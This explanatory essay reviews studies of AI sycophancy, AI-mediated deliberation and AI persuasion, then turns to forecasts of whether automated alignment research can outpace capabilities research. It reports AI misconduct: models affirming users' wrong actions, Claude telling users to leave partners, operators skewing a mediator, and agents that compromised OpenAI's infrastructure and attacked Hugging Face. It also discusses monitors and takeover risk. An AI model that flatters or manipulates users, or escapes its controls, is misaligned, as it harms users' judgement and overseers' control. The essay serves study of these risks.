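Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, affirmed users' actions on average 49 per cent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. The community may sometimes be mistaken, and its verdicts reflect mostly American norms, but such a large difference is hard to explain by bad verdicts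 alone.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight exchanges with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Participants in all three experiments then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

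| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone of the reply | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed author | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Each figure is the difference between the effect of a sycophantic reply and that of a non-sycophantic one. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, but that experiment was the most realistic, and a single conversation was enough to produce them. Whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference to either effect. Telling participants that the reply came from a person instead of an AI system made no significant difference either, so a label saying "written by AI" would probably not protect people.

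Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In these experiments, then, people preferred the replies that changed their views in ways a good advisor would not want. A laboratory that trained its model on these ratings would make the problem worse.

The evidence on action is thinner, because participants only stated their intentions and nobody checked who apologised. The comparison is also between two AI systems, so it doesn't show how far either moved people from where they would have ended up alone. No outsider judged who was right in the real conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. A 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues offers a possible explanation that doesn't depend on who was right. In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic model's replies mentioned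 the other person and their point of view significantly less often. If Ruth and her brother Daniel quarrelled about the care home, an advisor that never asked Ruth what Daniel was worried about could harden her position without saying anything false.

### Written agreement in a divided group

An AI mediator has to consider everyone in a dispute. In 2024 a team led by Google DeepMind published one in *Science*. They called it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that people can reach agreement through free and reasoned discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It works entirely in writing:

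1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political or social question.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many possible group statements.
3. Another model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule and shows the group the most widely acceptable result.
5. Each member writes a critique of it.
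6. The language model drafts new statements that take account of the critiques, and the system selects among them in the same way.
7. The members judge the revised statement.

Suppose five neighbours are discussing cars in the town centre. Draft A would ban cars at once. Draft B would ban them at weekends, exempt disabled drivers and review the ban after a year. Draft C would leave the roads open and improve the buses.

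| Neighbours | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | B | C |
| Two | C | B | A |
| One | B | A | C |

Only one neighbour likes B best. But if the voting rule compares the drafts in pairs, B beats A by three votes to two, because the two who like C best prefer B to A. B also beats C by three to two, so the group sees B. The two who wanted open roads might then object that B doesn't exempt delivery vans, and the second round could add that exemption.

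The experiments had 5,734 participants. Group members preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion. The revised statements incorporated dissenting members' critiques without overriding the majority's position. The team found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

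A preference of 56 per cent is modest, since 50 would mean no preference. The researchers picked the human mediators at random from ordinary participants to write for their group, so the study shows that the machine did somewhat better than an amateur. A professional mediator might have done better than the machine. The researchers acknowledge that the machine does not check facts or keep a discussion on topic. A group that shares a false belief could therefore agree on a statement that repeats it.

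The study measured how much people liked the statements and whether their views changed. People can approve a statement without giving anything up, and the neighbours might all sign draft B in March and find out in June which of them have to park half a mile from home.

### Collecting values as a graph

The Habermas Machine starts from people's opinions about what to do, while Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, start from the values behind those opinions. A language model interviews people about what they think matters in a particular situation and writes each answer as a "values card". The cards become the points of a "moral graph".

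Each link in the graph has three parts: a context, one values card, and another card that people consider wiser in that context. For example:

- Context: an adult is deciding on care for a parent who once made her promise never to use a care home.
- Card 1: she keeps to exactly what she promised.
- Card 2: she attends to what her parent was afraid of when he asked for the promise, and looks for an arrangement that would spare him that.

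Participants read a short story about someone who moves from card 1 to card 2 and say whether she has become wiser. If 40 out of 50 say yes, the graph gets a strong link from card 1 to card 2. The link applies only in this context. In a graph about lending money to friends, people might well think the exact promise is the wiser guide.

Unlike a vote, this process can rank a value first even if few people held it at the start. In a trial, 500 Americans considered three deliberately divisive requests to a chatbot, including one for advice about abortion. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had named these people as experts. About 89 per cent of participants felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not won.

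Those percentages measure liking. The links come closer to measuring lasting endorsement than most of the other evidence does, because they record whether people regard a change of values as an improvement. Coherent extrapolated volition would have a machine predict such judgements, whereas here people make them. But they make them in one sitting, about a stranger in a short story. A participant who thinks card 2 is wiser for the daughter in the story may still hold to card 1 when her own father is in hospital. The interviewing model also helps to word the cards, and if it described one value slightly more warmly, people could make a link that they would not otherwise have made.

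Klingefjord and colleagues want laboratories to train AI systems on such graphs. They argue that systems which only do what their operators intend will wage wars and make addictive products when told to. Their proposal is meant to address both human and AI alignment, since people would use AI to state their values more clearly and then use the resulting graphs to align AI.

### AI against expert persuaders

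*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence on changed views. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted in writing with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or one of several leading AI models. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The figures below show how many more points each kind of persuader moved people than the control conversation did.

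| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 12.9 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by only about one point, which could be due to chance. None of the 275 people assessed individually in the first two studies did better than the AI average.

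Speed mattered most. Over six exchanges, the AI models averaged about 294 words per message, each written in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI models write messages of human length at human speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This number predicted persuasiveness very well across the different kinds of persuader. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that also suggest factual detail is the main source of persuasiveness. It also reports conflicting results on whether tailoring messages to the individual helps.

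Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. Clients often can't judge the experts they rely on, and the same problem arises here, though most people believe they can judge in this setting.

A fourth experiment measured action by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI model or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI model by 21.3 pence. The money was real, but the amounts were small, and someone who gives away 20 pence of a bonus might not agree to a monthly payment.

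In September 2026 the researchers wrote to all the participants again. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people re-rated their views, typically ten months after their conversation. Among them, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

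One conversation with an AI model changes most people's politics very little in the long run. This is less reassuring for people who talk to AI systems every day, since nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The researchers also paid volunteers to spend a median of 14 minutes with a stranger. A campaign would struggle to get that much attention from voters, and a friend or a doctor might be more persuasive than any of the strangers in the study.

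### How mediation and manipulation use the same ability

A mediator and a manipulator both have to know what each side will accept and how to present it. An AI system can use the same predictions to do either, and the difference lies in what it uses them to achieve.

In the example of the five neighbours, the Habermas Machine's method would choose draft B, the weekend ban. If whoever runs the system wanted a complete ban, they could remove B from the list. Draft A would then beat draft C by three votes to two, because the neighbour who liked B best prefers A to C. The predictions would still be accurate, the voting rule would be unchanged and the neighbours would be told nothing false, but they would never see the proposal that most of them would have preferred. The operator could also keep B but word it badly, which would be less obvious.

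Persuasion works similarly. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems talked people out of conspiracy theories and others in which they talked people into them. An AI system that can produce 37 relevant claims in a quarter of an hour could give Ruth a far better picture of her father's options than a tired hospital social worker could, but those claims could also all favour the care home that is paying for the service.

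Banning the ability would therefore also mean losing the mediation. People could instead restrict how an operator uses it. For a group, they could let members add their own drafts and publish the ones the system rejected. For an individual, they could require the system to argue the other side just as hard. These measures would catch a crude bias, but they wouldn't help much if the system were wrong about which facts matter, or if the user had no energy left for a second set of arguments.

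Hackenburg and colleagues also worry about who controls the systems. If both sides in an election use the same model, the company that built it could sway the result by deciding which positions the model will argue for. But a small charity might gain an advocate it could not otherwise afford.

### Conversations in which users hand over value judgements

Records of real use show what people ask of AI systems outside experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read and rated the conversations, and the researchers saw only summaries.

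One of their scales concerns how far a user hands over moral judgement to the AI:

| Rating | What the conversation looks like |
|---|---|
| None | The AI system helps the user to clarify her own values |
| Mild | She sometimes asks its opinion but keeps the decision |
| Moderate | She regularly asks it what is right, for example whether she is a good person |
| Severe | She relies on it systematically and may say that she trusts no other moral guidance |

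Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have between 10,000 and 100,000 severe cases daily. Two other scales covered distorted beliefs about reality and actions that people delegate to the AI. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three scales, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

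In one group of severe cases, about romantic relationships, users repeatedly asked whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, without asking what the users wanted from the relationship. The users accepted its verdicts. This looks very much like the sycophancy in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, except that nobody had set Claude up to behave this way.

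These ratings measure potential harm, which may not occur. For example, a woman who asks Claude whether her partner is abusive may get the right answer and leave a dangerous man. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million, users had adopted distorted beliefs. In 0.018 per cent, or about 270, they had acted against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it, and one summary includes the phrase "it wasn't me".

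The researchers detected no case in that sample of a user making a value judgement against her own values. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because they could detect a case only if the user came to regret the judgement and told Claude so in the same conversation. Someone who has gradually taken on an AI system's view of her marriage has no reason to complain, and if she realises years later what happened, her realisation will not appear in the record.

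In a validation test, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human rating, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A model that always answered "mild" would meet it whenever the human rating was "none", "mild" or "moderate". The analysis also covers only one company's product. It treats each conversation separately, so it can't show how one person changes over a year.

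Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received higher approval than average. Approval was below average when users had visibly acted or judged against their own values, probably because many of them expressed regret, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs. People therefore seem able to penalise harm they notice, but ratings taken at the end of a conversation miss harm they notice only later or not at all.

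One test examined whether selecting answers with a preference model changes how often AI takes over users' judgement. Preference models predict which answers people will prefer, and developers use them to reward good answers in training. The researchers had Claude generate 3,600 artificial conversations that invited a model to take over a user's judgement, and kept the 360 most likely to elicit this. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest didn't make such takeovers much more or less common. Training on raw approval would probably be worse, but the result means that ordinary training doesn't correct the problem.

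The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the newer models may have behaved differently. The mix of people who rate conversations may also have changed.

### What would count as lasting endorsement

Few of these studies followed anyone beyond a single session or conversation.

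| Study | Liking | Changed view | Changed action | Lasting endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ikeda | No | Yes | No | No |
| Aharoni and colleagues; Dillion and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wolff | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Landes and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Intentions only | No |
| Tessler and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
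| Klingefjord and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Judgements about other people's changes |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Gifts of up to £1 | Whether views lasted, but not whether people endorsed them |
| Sharma and colleagues | Yes | Only if users mentioned it | Only if users mentioned it | Only regret within the same conversation |

People can keep a view without endorsing how they came to hold it. Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not faded significantly two months later. That lasting change is good news because the theories were false. When a moral view changes, however, the fact that the change lasts doesn't show whether the argument for it was good, since the person may have been persuaded by a bad argument and then forgotten it.

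Studies of lasting effects also need many participants. Suppose people's ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points. By a common rule of thumb, a study needs about 16 × (25 ÷ effect)² people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect. Detecting the AI models' immediate effect of 12.9 points would take about 60 people per group. Detecting the 1.9 points that remained would take about 2,800 per group, and the researchers would have to reach them all again for the follow-up.

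A direct test would first ask people what they want help with and what would count as a good result. Some would then talk to an AI advisor, some to a friend and some to nobody. Months later, the researchers would show everyone their original answers and the strongest objections to their present view, and ask whether they still held that view. They would also explain how the AI advisor had chosen its questions and arguments. If Ruth learned that the advisor had chosen the ones most likely to make her book the room, and she no longer trusted her decision, that would be good evidence of manipulation, even if every fact it gave her was true.

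## Laboratory records and forecasts on whether help will come in time

AI help with alignment can come too late, just as an AI advisor is no use to Ruth's father if it finds him the perfect flat on Tuesday but he had to leave the hospital on Monday. Before any AI system can escape human control, people need AI systems that can do the required research, good reason to trust those systems, and companies willing to use them.

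Suppose a company has a capable AI research assistant in January 2028, then spends six months testing it and three more moving staff and computing power to alignment. If a system that could escape control arrives in January 2029, the assistant has three months to work on alignment. These dates are invented, but they show why a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive isn't enough to determine whether the assistant's help will come in time. If both systems arrived ten years later, human researchers would have ten more years, but the assistant would still have three months.

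### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes the problem as a race between two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, companies use AI systems to build more capable ones, which then do the next round of work faster and better. In the safety loop, people safely use AI systems to reduce the danger from the next ones. He considers alignment research the most important way to do this, but AI systems could also fix the security holes that a rogue system would exploit, forecast how dangerous a planned system will be, or help rival countries check that each is keeping an agreement to slow down. The safety loop has to outpace the capabilities loop or hold it back. But a company that stops making its systems more capable also stops getting systems that are better at safety research.

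The best time to use AI systems for safety work is what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", when they are capable enough to improve safety a great deal but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. A month's delay helps less before then, because the systems can do little, and is more dangerous afterward, because people then depend on the systems choosing not to take over.

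Carlsmith isn't sure that people will get to use a "sweet spot", when AI systems are useful enough to help with safety but not yet too dangerous. Systems might become dangerous before they become useful enough, companies might rush through the safe period, or people might fail to get good work out of the systems while it lasts. He also grants that there is reason to be sceptical of developers who race towards dangerous systems while promising to stop at the last moment.

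One reader doubted that there is a safety loop comparable to the capabilities loop. They saw no reason to think that AI systems would be as useful for safety as for capabilities, or that less work remained on safety than on capabilities. The amount of remaining work matters because, even if AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, dangerous capabilities will still come first if they need three more years of human work and alignment needs six.

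### Whether capabilities research is easier to automate

AI systems might be able to automate capabilities research long before they can do much for safety. Carlsmith lists this among his practical worries, and a reader of his later essay on automating alignment research gave two reasons to expect it. Companies can ultimately judge capabilities by objective results, such as revenue, but have to judge alignment by human judgement, which may be wrong. They can also recover from a failed attempt to make a system more capable and try again. The reader concluded that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on alignment. Carlsmith replied that this was very possible.

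His main counter-argument is again that companies have commercial reasons to solve evaluation problems, because these problems also slow capabilities research. For example, a company that asks an AI system how to build a more capable successor may get a flattering plan based on the company's mistaken ideas, and that plan will fail.

Another reader thought companies could get round the problem. Imagine an AI system whose goal is to have its owner press a reward button. The owner gives it $100,000 and promises to press the button a year after withdrawing $1 billion from the same account, provided that lawyers and accountants find nothing wrong in the meantime. The owner doesn't need to know how to judge business plans, only to check whether the money has arrived. This arrangement could work for much of the economy, but it fails for alignment because the owner could no longer withhold the reward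 after a successful AI takeover.

Carlsmith had pointed out that training on such distant rewards would be slow, since each attempt could take years. The reader answered that people reached the Moon without first practising on other Moon landings. That is fair for a system that can already make and carry out long plans, but it is less helpful to a company still trying to build one. Evaluation could therefore delay capabilities research for some time yet.

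When an AI reviewer finds a gap in a safety argument, a person can usually check whether the gap is real, but they have no similar way to check that the reviewer hasn't missed one. Carlsmith replied that, as long as the AI isn't scheming, capabilities researchers face much the same difficulty when they ask it for new model designs. But a company can profit from a good design even if the AI missed a better one, whereas a safety argument that misses one danger may be worthless.

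Alignment research could also fall behind capabilities research without any such asymmetry. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that automated safety research goes badly wrong while capabilities research continues, and an equal chance of the reverse. The reverse would give people extra time, but that possibility would not help them if safety research were the one that failed.

Limits on computing power may favour alignment research over capabilities research. Capabilities research often needs huge training runs, and adding AI researchers cannot make those runs much faster if the company has no spare chips. Some safety research depends more on thought than on computing, so extra AI labour could speed it up more. This advantage would shrink if the important failures appeared only in the largest models.

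### Why automating most of the work may not be enough

Suppose AI systems do a share *a* of a project *k* times as fast as people, who do the rest at their old speed. The whole project then speeds up by:

1 ÷ ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computers. The table applies it to an alignment project that would take people three years, with AI doing its share 50 times as fast. Both numbers are illustrative.

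| Share AI does | Total speed-up | Time for three years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 18 months |
| 80% | 4.6 times | 7.8 months |
| 95% | 14.5 times | 2.5 months |
| 100% | 50 times | 3 weeks |

When the AI does 80 per cent of the work, people's own work takes 7.2 of the 7.8 months. Making the AI twice as fast would save only about nine days, while raising its share to 90 per cent would cut the total to 4.2 months. At 80 per cent, the assistant that had three months before the deadline would get through about 14 months' worth of work, less than half the project.

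The formula also shows how a modest difference in the share of work AI can do could determine whether capabilities or alignment finishes first. Suppose each would take three years without AI, and AI can do 95 per cent of the capabilities work but only 80 per cent of the alignment work. The capabilities work is finished in two and a half months, when the alignment work is about a third done.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become a bottleneck of this kind at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. In alignment research, the work left to people would probably include the judgements that Bowkis and colleagues consider hard to supervise, such as deciding what a test result means for the next system. A company in a hurry could let AI make those judgements too, which would finish the project sooner but give the company less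 reason to trust the result.

### OpenAI's Superalignment programme

In July 2023 OpenAI launched Superalignment, a programme to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and pledged it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Carlsmith quotes the programme's goal of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then using vast computing power to run the research on a much larger scale. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

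This is weak evidence about whether the research plan could have worked, because AI agents of the time could not run experiments on their own for days. Wen, Leike and colleagues published their trial of automated alignment researchers almost two years later. The episode is better evidence for another of Carlsmith's worries, that companies will not invest enough. Despite a public pledge of time and computing power, the programme lasted less than a quarter of its planned length.

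### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, by the company's own measurements, OpenAI had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that does clearly specified research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028, eight months after the original Superalignment deadline.

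Before June, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours in total than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August they worked 3.1 hours for every hour of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. These figures measure how much people use agents, so work on a bad idea can raise them as much as work that leads to a discovery.

The agents' success rates are more informative, and they generally rose between January and July. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome. That makes sense for ordinary coding, but it makes the success rates least informative about the hardest parts of alignment research, where outcomes are often uncertain. Agents also did very little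 high-level planning, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

Anthropic measured how Claude and its staff divide the company's AI research and development. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26 per cent of this work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task if it can do most of the work from a general request while a person supervises. Claude at least "collaborated" on more than 90 per cent of the work, meaning it did large parts under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

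The share of research that Claude leads is a poor guide to how much faster research is going. If Claude did that 26 per cent fifty times as fast, and supervision took no time, research overall would go only 1.3 times as fast. If Claude also doubled the speed of another 64 per cent by collaborating, research would go about 2.4 times as fast. The fiftyfold and twofold speed-ups are invented, but the example shows that work Claude only helps with could matter more than work it leads.

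METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) made a related criticism of Anthropic's February risk report. METR thought the report's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR also doubted the evidence from a staff survey, because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

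Both laboratories chose their own measures and reported on themselves, though Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor key figures. Their headline numbers also combine all kinds of AI research, from making models more capable to making them safe, so Claude might lead far more or far less than 26 per cent of the safety work.

### How much AI labour goes to safety

Anthropic reported that in a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work. The share was about 12 per cent for research driven by AI. The company cautioned that safety research can take a lot of time while needing less computing power than training a frontier model, so these percentages may understate the effort.

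They may also overstate the amount of alignment research. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, says the same spending goes towards safety monitoring, which by itself doesn't make the next model better aligned. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions, or more than 20,000 in the sample Anthropic analysed. The system also flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of them reach a person.

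One critic of plans for automated alignment doubts that companies would put enough AI labour into it even if they could. Companies already employ many human researchers and have most of them working on capabilities, and the critic expects them to divide AI researchers the same way. The leading company will have a rival a few months behind, and can always cite that rival as a reason not to turn to safety yet. A company might reply that today's systems are far from dangerous and that it will change its priorities when that is no longer true. The critic would find this easier to believe if companies changed their priorities now.

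Anthropic's figures partly support the critic, since about 94 per cent of the computing power went to work other than safety. But safety's share was twice as high in AI-driven research, and one would expect it to be lower if the company kept its AI labour away from safety.

A small share might also be enough. If a company always gives alignment 5 per cent of its labour, and AI makes all its labour ten times as productive, alignment research speeds up tenfold along with everything else. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly alignment gets harder as systems become more capable. As a rough comparison, 12 per cent of Anthropic's 30,000 agents would be 3,600, or 400 times as many as the nine in Wen and colleagues' April trial. But Anthropic may not divide its agents in the same way as its computing power, and those nine agents had a numerical score to guide them.

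### When useful and dangerous abilities arrive together

OpenAI announced its research intern less than two months after discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 20 July, it temporarily shut down a training service after finding that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened safeguards. On 7 August, it placed further restrictions on Astra, a new model, because of early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities.

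OpenAI was able to stop the agents, and they did not escape control permanently. But it had to restrict its most capable research agents just as they were becoming useful, which makes a long period of useful but not yet dangerous agents look less likely. An agent that is good at finding holes in software can help a laboratory secure its systems, but it can also use that skill to break out of them.

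The restrictions affected Astra-class models much more than research as a whole. In the week after 7 August, the computing power that OpenAI gave to these models in the training it analysed fell by a further 59.2 per cent. The amount for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up about 85 per cent of the loss. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI concludes that computing power freed by new controls will naturally go to other research. That research may or may not include alignment.

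### Forecasts of how long people will have

OpenAI's target of March 2028 is an ambition as well as a forecast. If OpenAI meets it, and the automated researcher can also do alignment research, as the company expects, help could arrive 18 months after the research intern. But the same system could begin speeding up capabilities research on the same day. OpenAI acknowledges that it "cannot assume" progress in alignment and safety will keep pace, and that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also warned that such self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control.

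One reader of Carlsmith's essay expects a different order of events, and thinks people will most likely build a superintelligence directly by finding a better learning algorithm. The reader compares this to AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at several board games after people designed its learning method. In this forecast, superintelligence follows the discovery very quickly and needs little computing power. Present-day AI assistants could help until then, but the systems they studied might differ greatly from the dangerous one.

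If the first capable assistants arrive early, they will probably resemble today's models, which Carlsmith thinks makes scheming less likely. A much later arrival would give people longer to prepare, but the assistants may be less familiar.

The possibilities differ in how they divide the available time between people working largely unaided and people working with capable assistants.

| What happens | Time before capable assistants arrive | Time with capable assistants |
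|---|---|---|
| Automated research by 2028, then very fast progress | Under two years | Perhaps months |
| Automated research by 2028, then slow progress | Under two years | Years |
| Automated research decades from now, then very fast progress | Decades | Perhaps months |
| Sudden discovery of a new learning algorithm | Until the discovery, unless current methods produce such assistants first | Little or none after the discovery |

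Someone who expects the third outcome has good reason to fund human researchers now, but someone who expects the first would do better to prepare tests, computing power and staff before the assistants arrive. Nine months of preparation afterwards could use up all the available time.

Records of research speed could help show which outcome is becoming more likely, but they would have to separate capabilities research from alignment research. A laboratory could pick a fixed set of tasks of each kind and report every few months how long they take with AI help, including the time people spend checking the work. If the capabilities tasks kept getting faster and the alignment tasks didn't, the laboratory would have an early warning that help with alignment might come too late.

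### Calls to slow development

Slowing capabilities research would give AI assistants more time, and better assistants would get more done in each extra month. A six-month delay gives unaided researchers six months' worth of research. If AI did 80 per cent of their work fifty times as fast, the same delay would give them about 28 months' worth. Carlsmith is therefore inclined to save a limited amount of restraint for the sweet spot. He also notes that the amount may not be fixed, since an early pause could give companies and governments practice that makes a later one easier.

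By September 2026, leaders of competing AI companies were themselves asking for a slowdown. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and wanted mandatory safety rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for government regulation and a broader slowdown the following weekend. According to Ghaffary, OpenAI's Sam Altman also urged a slower pace, but he and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would manage this safely on their own. President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

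Voluntary restraint is difficult because each company may prefer that all of them slow down, but would lose ground if it slowed down alone. In 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a statement describing this pressure on companies and countries and warning that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress across all frontier AI development. In June, Anthropic had called for a global mechanism that would let developers slow down or pause and verify that others had done the same.

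IFP, an American think tank, has proposed rules that would take effect only if automated research became dangerous enough. Policymakers would decide in advance which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If research crossed a threshold, the rules would give companies incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as running existing models for customers and developing new applications.

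OpenAI's experience in August suggests that the rules would have to cover where the resources go. When the company restricted Astra, it moved most of the computing power to training other models. Moving it to customers instead would slow the capabilities loop but would not speed up the safety loop unless someone also gave the assistants alignment research to do.
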